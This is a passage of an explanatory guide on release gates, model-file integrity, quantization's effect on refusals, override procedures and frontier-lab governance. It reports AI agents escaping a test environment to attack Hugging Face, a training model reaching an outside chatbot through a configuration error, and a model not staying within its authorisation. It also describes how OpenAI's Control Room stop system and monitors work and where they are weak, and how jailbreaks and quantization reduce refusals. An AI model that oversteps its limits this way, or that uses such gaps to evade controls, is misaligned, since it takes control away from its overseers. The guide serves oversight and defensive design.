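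The comparison covered only the weights. The quantizing program can also write the calibration file's path on the publisher's computer into the metadata, which changes the digest of the whole file. Anyone rebuilding the file has to reproduce that path exactly or leave it out of the comparison.

The calibration file was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai regenerated one from the same model and the same sample text, but none of its 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, yet using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself, not just a description of how they made it.

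### How a compiler changes the stored bytes

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to calculate

> 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60

If a processor rounds 5.6088 to 5.61 after the multiplication, the answer is 0.01. Many processors can also do both steps as one operation and round only at the end, which gives 0.0088. Combining the steps is called floating-point contraction. It is often faster, and some compilers do it by default.

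*Reproducible floating-point results* (2025), a proposal to the C++ standards committee, shows that the choice of compiler can change a program's output. One short program prints a distance of 0.0999997 with one compiler, 0.0999999 with another, and 0.1 when the second compiler targets a particular family of Intel processors.

Such small differences matter in quantization because the program chooses a scale for each block by trying several and keeping the one with the smallest rounding error. If two scales are almost equally good, a difference in the last digit can change which one the program keeps, and that can change the numbers stored for the whole block.

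Liu and Tsai converted the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on both processor families. With the default settings, three of the four formats they tried produced different files. When they compiled the program with `-ffp-contract=off`, which turns contraction off, the files matched in all four formats.

The setting had almost no effect on quality. The 4-bit model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%. The increase is too small to distinguish from chance, although the test covered only one model in one format. A contributor has proposed making the setting the default in llama.cpp's quantization code, but the proposal was still open in September 2026.

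### Why a near match is not enough

A verifier who doesn't know the build settings can't expect identical bytes, and may be tempted to accept a nearly identical file. In the experiment above, turning contraction on or off changed 0.22% of the weights in the 4-bit file, mostly by tiny amounts.

Any allowance for legitimate differences between the files also leaves room for tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small, randomly placed edits to the 1.5-billion-parameter model could pass as legitimate variation. More edits can go undetected when the verifier has to allow for more build environments.

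A few well-chosen edits can also do more harm than millions of random ones. In one test, edits that stayed within every limit changed the model's next word for two of three prompts. An exact comparison would catch all of these edits, so it's better to adjust the build settings until untampered rebuilds match exactly than to accept near matches.

### Checking a sample of blocks

Rebuilding a large model takes time, so the retailer might rebuild only a random sample of its blocks. Suppose the file has 10,000 blocks and someone has altered 10 of them. Each random draw then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting an altered block. If the retailer draws with replacement, meaning that it can pick the same block twice, the chance of missing all 10 in *n* draws is

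> (1 − 10/10,000)ⁿ = 0.999ⁿ

This reaches 5% when

> *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

About 3,000 draws give a 95% chance of picking at least one altered block. If the retailer never picks the same block twice, about 2,600 are enough, but that is still more than a quarter of the file. If only one block is altered, the retailer has to check 9,500 blocks for the same chance.

Real files have many more blocks, about 27 million for a 7-billion-parameter model. Liu and Tsai calculate that if 100 of them are altered, checking about 810,000 blocks, or only 3% of the file, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. However, the verifier must also confirm that the source weights for each checked block are genuine. If the developer signed a single digest for the whole source file, this means downloading all 14 GB of it. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer a full rebuild wherever one is possible.

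### Rebuild, control the conversion, or test again

Rebuilding is most useful for a converted file from an outside publisher. The retailer can repeat the conversion and compare the digests instead of trusting the publisher's account of it. But the retailer needs all the inputs to the conversion, which few publishers provide.

A match proves only that the deployed file was faithfully converted from the signed one. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantized. A faithful conversion of such a model would pass the comparison, and a safety evaluation of the original could miss the problem.

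If the retailer does the conversion itself, it can use a trusted pipeline. The pipeline verifies the signature on the original weights, converts them on a machine that the developers can't change, and signs a record like this one:

```yaml
output:           sha256:6e1d...   # the 4-bit file that production loads
source_weights:   sha256:9f2c...
format:           Q4_K_M
tensor_formats:   sha256:b4a0...   # exceptions to the format above
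calibration_file: sha256:27fc...
converter:        sha256:d58b...   # the quantizing program
compiler_flags:   -ffp-contract=off
processor:        x86_64
signed_by:        conversion-service
```

The record links the signed file to the deployed one by listing the conversion's inputs and build settings. It's useful even when a conversion can't be repeated exactly, which may be true of methods that run on GPUs. But anyone who controls the conversion service can sign a false record. To check the service, a second team can occasionally rebuild a file from the listed inputs and settings. Liu and Tsai propose a public version of this check, in which independent rebuilders publish their results in a log that nobody can edit without detection.

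IBM's *gguf* repository is an example of controlled conversion. An automated pipeline converts Granite models to GGUF, tests them and publishes them, using a version of the conversion software that IBM sets for each type of model. One suggested manual test is to ask the model why the sky is blue and check the answer for words such as "Rayleigh". After release, IBM can also run open benchmarks of general knowledge, answers from retrieved documents, and tool use. These tests can show that a converted model still works, but none of the open benchmarks measures whether it still refuses harmful requests.

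The third response is to repeat the safety evaluation on the converted file. Only this response measures how the deployed agent behaves, and it works even if the retailer knows nothing about the conversion. However, it can't prove where the file came from, and it's unlikely to find a hidden trigger.

For the refund agent, the best choice is to convert the model to 4-bit in the trusted pipeline and then evaluate the converted file. If the manifest lists that file's digest, the gate won't accept a pass for the original weights and will require a new test. Converting the model after the gate wouldn't trigger a new test.

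### How quantization changes refusals

Repeating a six-hour evaluation for every converted file is slow, so teams may prefer to check only that the smaller model is still capable. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a small Llama model whose quality score rose by 8 points.

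Seven of those nine files used GPTQ or AWQ, two common 4-bit methods. Q4_K_M changed refusals much less, by at most 2.73 points according to a model-based grader. The study covered six models with at most about 7 billion parameters, so it's weak evidence that Q4_K_M would be safe for the retailer's much larger model.

Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of them, compared with 45.0% for the original. But the copy also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so the change was not clearly an improvement. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, and a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0%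 for the original. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

Quantizing to Q4_K_M did not shift Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B, but another build with the same number of bits per weight did shift the Qwen model. A pass for one 4-bit file is therefore poor evidence that another would pass, even if both were made from the same original model.

In Kaya's experiments, the grader's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts even for 8-bit copies, but the changes largely cancelled out and the overall rate barely moved. So a few changed verdicts don't show that a conversion has made a model less safe. The retailer should compare the original and converted agents' overall rates on the same prompts, and hold the converted agent to the same limit as any other release.

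The grader can also exaggerate the effect. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) studied eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. When a program identified refusals by looking for typical phrases, 4-bit quantization appeared to reduce them by 4.7 points. After using human labels to correct for grading errors, the paper estimated that harmful compliance had risen by 2.6 points. An earlier version of the program had missed some refusals because one family of models wrote them with curly apostrophes.

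Some quantization leaves the model file untouched. To save memory, a serving engine can store its working notes on the conversation, called the KV cache, with fewer bits. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how this affected refusals on 320 harmful prompts:

| Model | Original | 8-bit cache | 4-bit cache | 2-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 13.4% |
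| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 16.6% |

The 8-bit and 4-bit cache settings made little difference to these rates, but the 2-bit setting removed much of the models' tendency to refuse. Changing the cache setting doesn't change the digest of the weights, so the manifest needs to include the setting, and the evaluation has to use the same one.

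### Merged adapters and compiled models

Merging an adapter's weights into the base model saves the serving engine some work on every answer, but the merged file has a new digest, so neither the base model's signature nor the adapter's covers it. The simplest fix is to keep the two files separate and have the engine combine them when it runs. If that is too slow, the trusted pipeline can merge them and record both inputs. It should also record the order of the steps, because quantizing after the merge can give different weights from quantizing the base model first.

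Compiling a model turns it into a program for a particular type of GPU. The compiler may combine or reorder calculations, and may choose different methods on different machines, so a rebuilt file may not match the deployed one even if nobody has tampered with either. Compiling the model in a trusted pipeline and evaluating the compiled version is usually more practical than checking it against a rebuild.

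The evaluation should use the same hardware as production. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a model's answers can change with the GPU version, the number of GPUs, and the number of requests processed together. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because a tiny rounding difference early in an answer can lead to a different line of reasoning. Abbas and colleagues found that, with one common 8-bit method, changing which requests the GPU processed together altered at least 57% as many answers as the quantization itself. The retailer should therefore also test the agent under realistic traffic, since sending one request at a time could give different results.

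## Who can override the gate, and how AI developers use theirs

The retailer now has gates on the main branch, in the registry, in the cluster and in the serving engine. Its developers cannot change any of them, but other people can. One engineer can delete the hook on the Git server, another can exempt the support agent's namespace from the webhook, and whoever manages the signing keys can approve any model.

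A server-side gate therefore moves trust from the many people who write changes to the few who run the gate. This helps because five administrators are easier to supervise than 200 developers. But administrators also face deadlines, and an administrator's stolen password is more useful to an attacker than a developer's.

### Administrators who are exempt

Platforms often exempt administrators from the rules, as GitHub does by default with branch protection. A badly written rule can block every merge, and somebody has to be able to repair it. But repairing a rule does not require permission to merge without it, so the retailer can let administrators edit the rule without letting them bypass it.

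The main safeguard is two-person approval, in which a second administrator must confirm any change to the gate before it takes effect. The platform must enforce this and check that the two accounts belong to different people. A coding agent that works under an engineer's login should count as that engineer; otherwise one person could supply both approvals.

Suppose ten people administer the gate, and an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing each person's credentials in a given year. If one administrator can switch the gate off alone, the chance that the attacker gains this power is

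> 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If it takes two administrators, the attacker needs at least two sets of credentials, and the chance falls to

> 1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.4%

With only three administrators, the figures are about 3% and 0.03%. The calculation assumes the thefts are independent, which is optimistic because one convincing phishing email can reach every administrator at once.

Two-person approval does not stop two administrators who agree to skip a check. To catch this, the retailer needs a log of every change to the gate, stored where the administrators can't edit it. The log only helps if someone reads it, so each entry should send an alert to someone outside the administrators' team.

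A regular test can also reveal that a gate is off. Once a day, a small program could try to deploy a harmless manifest that has no passing evaluation, and raise an alarm if the cluster accepts it. This catches both deliberate exemptions and webhooks that someone forgot to turn back on after maintenance.

### Emergency releases

An emergency override, often called "break-glass" after the cover on a fire alarm, lets a release go ahead without a required check. Say version 42 of the support agent starts giving customers other people's addresses. A one-line change to the system prompt would stop it, but the required safety evaluation takes six hours.

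The retailer should first look for a remedy that needs no override. Staff may be able to switch off the order-lookup tool, or return to version 41 if its evidence is still valid. An override is reasonable when neither option would work, for example because version 41 has the same fault.

The override itself can be a signed record, much like the evidence that it replaces:

```yaml
override:        refund-safety      # the only check it excuses
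release:         sha256:d3f8...     # manifest of version 43
reason:          version 42 reveals customers' addresses
requested_by:    on-call-engineer
approved_by:     safety-lead
issued:          2026-11-14T03:10Z
expires:         2026-11-15T03:10Z
max_refund:      0                  # no refunds until the test passes
```

The gate checks both people's signatures, the manifest's digest and the expiry time. The record applies to only one check on one manifest, so the engineer can't also use it to add an unsigned adapter. The refund limit of zero reduces the risk while the evaluation is missing.

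A 24-hour limit leaves enough time to run the evaluation and repeat it if the server fails. Admission control alone cannot enforce this limit, because it does not stop copies of version 43 that are already running. The retailer also needs a scheduled check of running workloads, like the one Google uses on Borg. That check should alert the person who approved the override and keep refunds off. If it shut down version 43 and restored version 42, the leak would start again.

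Some products make overrides much easier. In Google Cloud's Binary Authorization for Kubernetes, a user who can create a pod can add a break-glass label to the request. The cluster then admits the pod without the required signatures and writes an entry in the audit log. This helps an engineer who is working alone at night. A coding agent with permission to create pods could also use the label, so the retailer would have to restrict who may use it or investigate every use.

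If the retailer overrides the refund evaluation twice a year, the procedure is probably working. Weekly overrides mean the evaluation is too slow or blocks too many good releases, and staff will soon approve override requests without reading them.

### Edits to the gate's policy

Someone who can edit the gate's policy can let a release through without an override. If a manager persuades an administrator to raise the limit for unauthorised refunds from 2% to 5%, every later release can pass under the new limit with valid signatures and no warning. Unlike an override, the new limit doesn't expire.

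The people who own the policy should therefore not also own the product or run the servers. At the retailer, the safety team could own the thresholds and the list of mandatory checks, while the platform team runs the gate and can load only a policy that the safety team has signed. An administrator could still replace the gate's software, so changes to it also need a second approver.

A stricter limit can take effect immediately, because the worst result is a delayed release. A looser limit could take effect a day after approval, with a notice to everyone who relies on the gate. The delay gives colleagues time to object and discourages people from loosening a limit to meet a same-day deadline. If a release is urgent, overriding the gate for that release does less damage than loosening the limit for every release.

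Separate ownership works only if the owner can refuse to sign. A safety lead who reports to the manager of the delayed product may sign whatever that manager asks for, and keys and logs can't correct this.

### When the build system is compromised

An attacker who controls the build system may not need an administrator's permission. One such case began in March 2025 with `tj-actions/changed-files`, a small program that lists the files in a code change. More than 23,000 GitHub repositories used it in their CI jobs.

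StepSecurity, a company that monitors such jobs, noticed on 14 March that they were contacting an unexpected internet address. An attacker had got an access token for an account that could write to the program's repository, and moved the program's version labels to a malicious commit. A workflow that referred to an old version by its label therefore received the altered code, even though the workflow's own files had not changed.

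The code searched the CI machine's memory for passwords and keys and printed them in the job's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. GitHub removed the program the next day, and the maintainers later restored a clean version. Users then had to find every job that had run in the meantime, delete its log and replace the exposed secrets. Endor Labs, another security company, counted 218 repositories that had leaked secrets. This was a small share of those at risk, but some of the affected projects were themselves widely used.

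Pinning the dependency would have protected most users. Workflows that referred to the program by its full commit ID kept running the old code unless they updated that ID during the attack. GitHub has since given administrators a setting that rejects workflows with unpinned actions. A pinned program may still download something unpinned. Investigators linked the stolen token in this case to an earlier compromise of another shared action.

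Pinned software also needs updates, and an automatic update can bring in a malicious version within minutes of its release. The maintainers and GitHub dealt with this attack in about a day, so a rule to wait several days before adopting a new version would have avoided it. Urgent security fixes need an exception to that rule, with a reviewer who reads the change.

The most damaging secret for the retailer to lose would be the key that signs evaluation results, so no CI job should be able to read it. Each job should receive only a short-lived token for its own task. Blocking CI machines from contacting unknown addresses would also have helped detect the attack, but it could not have kept secrets out of a public log.

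### The change to Grok's system prompt

A release can also bypass its review without stolen credentials or a malicious dependency. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X.

According to xAI's statement on X, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies. Whoever made the change circumvented the company's code review process for prompt changes.

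The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to respond at any hour to problems that automated systems miss. It did not name the person responsible or explain how the change got past the review.

The new checks are hard to judge without that explanation. The production system evidently accepted an unreviewed prompt. Requiring more reviewers would not fix this if an employee could still write to production directly. The serving system would have to reject any prompt whose digest lacks a signed approval, and xAI didn't say in its statement whether its system does this.

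Publishing the prompts lets outsiders criticise them, but it doesn't prove that the published text is in use. Reviewing a prompt also has limits, as a second incident showed in July 2025. After Grok posted antisemitic messages, xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the bot and said the update had been active for 16 hours. Instructions from that code reached the model alongside the usual prompt, so a manifest for Grok would have to include the code that assembles the prompt.

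### Who decides at OpenAI

Developers of the most capable models publish more about who approves a release than about the systems that enforce the decision. OpenAI has disclosed a good deal about both, partly because of its security incidents in 2026.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards that a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve the recommendation, or reject it and go ahead against the group's advice. A board committee oversees these decisions.

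OpenAI's board committee may have more power. According to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch news report, the committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria. This lets people above OpenAI's management check its decisions, but only if the committee learns of a concern before the release.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes "High" capability as that which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as that which could open new ones. Models with High capability need sufficient safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development.

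The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Like a good override policy, these conditions require a reason and a public record, but they do not include an expiry date or approval by anyone outside the company.

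Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and it has kept using the framework's thresholds since. In August, it said it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in isolated environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally outside customers get access. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. The advisory group "may" review the decision, so its review does not seem to be required every time.

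Reviewing a model before staff use it is a sensible addition to a release gate, because an internal agent with access to company code and messages can do harm long before any customer sees it. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's employees can give internal models broader access to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure. When they do, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring.

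### Holding Astra back

OpenAI made such decisions under pressure with its Astra models. In July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what followed.

The company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one, and some resumed under new controls while others needed further changes. On 7 August, it decided that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities and required the strictest security for all jobs involving Astra or specialised cyber models.

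By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation met these requirements, but a significant number of jobs were still on hold until engineers could move them to environments that met the new standard. Safety and alignment research had priority. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold.

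This is a fail-closed rule tied to a deployment context. The same model could run in one environment and not in another, just as the retailer's agent needs a new evaluation when it moves from staff to customers. The August post does not say whether a technical control would have stopped a researcher from starting a paused job, or whether the pause depended on researchers following an instruction.

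The framework's text is stricter in one respect. For Critical cyber capability, it calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes the standard and decides when a model meets it, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the partial hold satisfied the rule.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so, and said that this required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had treated the model as possibly Critical for more than three weeks before it had enough evidence to be sure. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this as a general practice. If the company can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. A gate should handle an undecided evaluation the same way.

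OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its November post says it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters had reported in September that, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Holding it back had a commercial cost, which is some evidence that OpenAI's review can stop a release. But people made that decision, and the company has not described a system that would have blocked an attempt to deploy the model.

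OpenAI also uses restricted access, which falls between a full release and a block. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, which looks for security flaws and develops ways to exploit them, only to selected customers it had vetted. OpenAI planned to extend access over the following weeks to every approved customer of its programme for authorised security work. When access is restricted, the gate has to check who is using the model on every request, as well as whether the model may run at all.

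### A stop control outside the research jobs

OpenAI has described one technical control in detail, a system that can halt a research job within 35 seconds. It covers every research job that gets output from a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. Press accounts of the November post mention the 35-second figure, and OpenAI's *Control Room*, a separate post from the week before, confirms it.

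ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room, names the approved safety case that covers it, and receives an ID. A safety case is a documented argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.
2. Each time the job wants output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
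3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job still has permission. If so, it returns the model's answer.
4. If a person or a monitoring system decides to intervene, Control Room marks the ID as stopped.
5. The job's code may keep running and asking for answers, but the engine refuses.

The location of the check matters because researchers own the code of their jobs. If each job contained its own stop button, a researcher could leave it out or break it by mistake, and an agent that could edit the code might remove it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that research jobs are a poor place for critical protections because they are decentralised and change often. The inference layer has fewer, more uniform code paths. In Git hook terms, OpenAI has moved the check from the client to the server.

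The 35-second delay comes from a cache. Because the system receives so many requests, it stores permissions briefly instead of looking them up for every request, and a job can continue until its stored permission expires. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

For now, deciding to stop may take much longer than the stop itself. In August, OpenAI described a procedure in which it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a problem. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity, even if they were still unsure whether the problem was real. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, about an hour could pass before the 35-second stop began.

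The monitor can now act faster. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a second model monitors the training of every frontier model and can trigger Control Room to stop a job. OpenAI says this monitor detected an incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

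If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines reject all requests until it recovers. When OpenAI announced the system, this rule already covered research on frontier models, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days. An outage would halt a large amount of expensive work. OpenAI seems to have accepted that risk, which is the same choice as setting a Kubernetes webhook to `Fail`.

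Some weaknesses remain. The job specifies its own safety case, so someone has to confirm that the case fits what the job does. The system must also prevent a stopped job from registering again under a new ID. The job's code keeps running, so a program that the model has already written and started may continue until another control stops it. The system also needs every engine to take part, and The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

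CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the system. OpenAI has also not said how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

Control Room governs research, and OpenAI has not presented it as a release gate. According to Raj, the infrastructure that serves customers is more centralised and already has ways to take a model down. That is useful after a release, but it is different from being able to refuse to start a model that lacks approval. The public accounts describe a system that can enforce human decisions on safety cases for research jobs, but they don't describe an equivalent for releases to customers.

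### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the versions in force in 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient for release. Anthropic replaced those versions in February 2026, so they are only a rough guide to its current procedure.

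When the company strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also described technical controls: approval by two people for access to model weights, stricter procedures for changes, and software that lets only authorised programs run on staff computers. These are good protections against theft and tampering, but requiring two people to approve access to the weights doesn't ensure that the model has passed its safety tests.

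The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case and reviews it before an external launch. For some capabilities, the review also applies to large-scale internal use. An internal governance body decides whether the case is adequate.

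Unusually, Google has published details of a strong technical gate, Binary Authorization for Borg. In principle, it could prevent a model from starting without a signed approval from the governance body, but the public documents do not show that it does.

The table compares what the companies have disclosed.

| Activity | Who decides | Technical control described | Public evidence that the control enforces the decision |
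|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research jobs | Reviewers of the safety case; staff or a monitor can stop a job | Control Room | Yes, in OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI, release | Leadership, with advice and board oversight | Ways to take down a deployed model | Not shown |
| Anthropic, release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | Two-person approval for access to weights | Not shown |
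| Google DeepMind, release | An internal governance body | Checks on software that runs on Borg | Not shown |
| xAI, prompt changes | Code reviewers | Additional checks, promised in May 2025 | Not shown |

A company may have good reason not to publish such a link, because a detailed description could help an attacker. It may also have a gate that works well but not have thought it worth writing about. The question still matters, because the company behind Grok also had a review process, and an employee's change to Grok's prompt reached the public without going through it.

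### What the law requires before release

Laws in the EU and California now cover some of these decisions. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Companies can choose to show compliance through the EU's Code of Practice. A company that signs the code agrees to decide before release whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to hold the model back if they aren't. The company must also submit a report on the model to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release.

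California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report about a new model before or when they deploy it. The largest developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

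OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the European and Californian requirements. It covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasons for that judgment and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. This record could work like the evidence behind a release gate if someone turns the conditions into fields that software can check.

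None of these rules requires a technical gate. A company can comply by having a committee review the evidence and instruct its engineers, even if its deployment system would accept the model without the committee's approval. The security duties come closest, because they call for controls on access to model weights, but their main purpose is to prevent theft and tampering.

Lawmakers have reasonable grounds for leaving the enforcement method open. A law that prescribed signatures or admission webhooks could soon be out of date, and a company might satisfy it with a gate that checks very little. But if the method is left open, a regulator may learn only after an incident that nothing enforced the release decision. California's law partly addresses this. A large developer that describes a technical gate in its framework is legally required to follow that description, though this requirement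 also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

California's first major enforcement test may already have begun. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

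OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to internal models and systems, which may include source code, model checkpoints and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. With that much access, an evaluator could also try to deploy a harmless model without approval to see whether any check blocks it, but ITPro's account of the first phase includes no such test.
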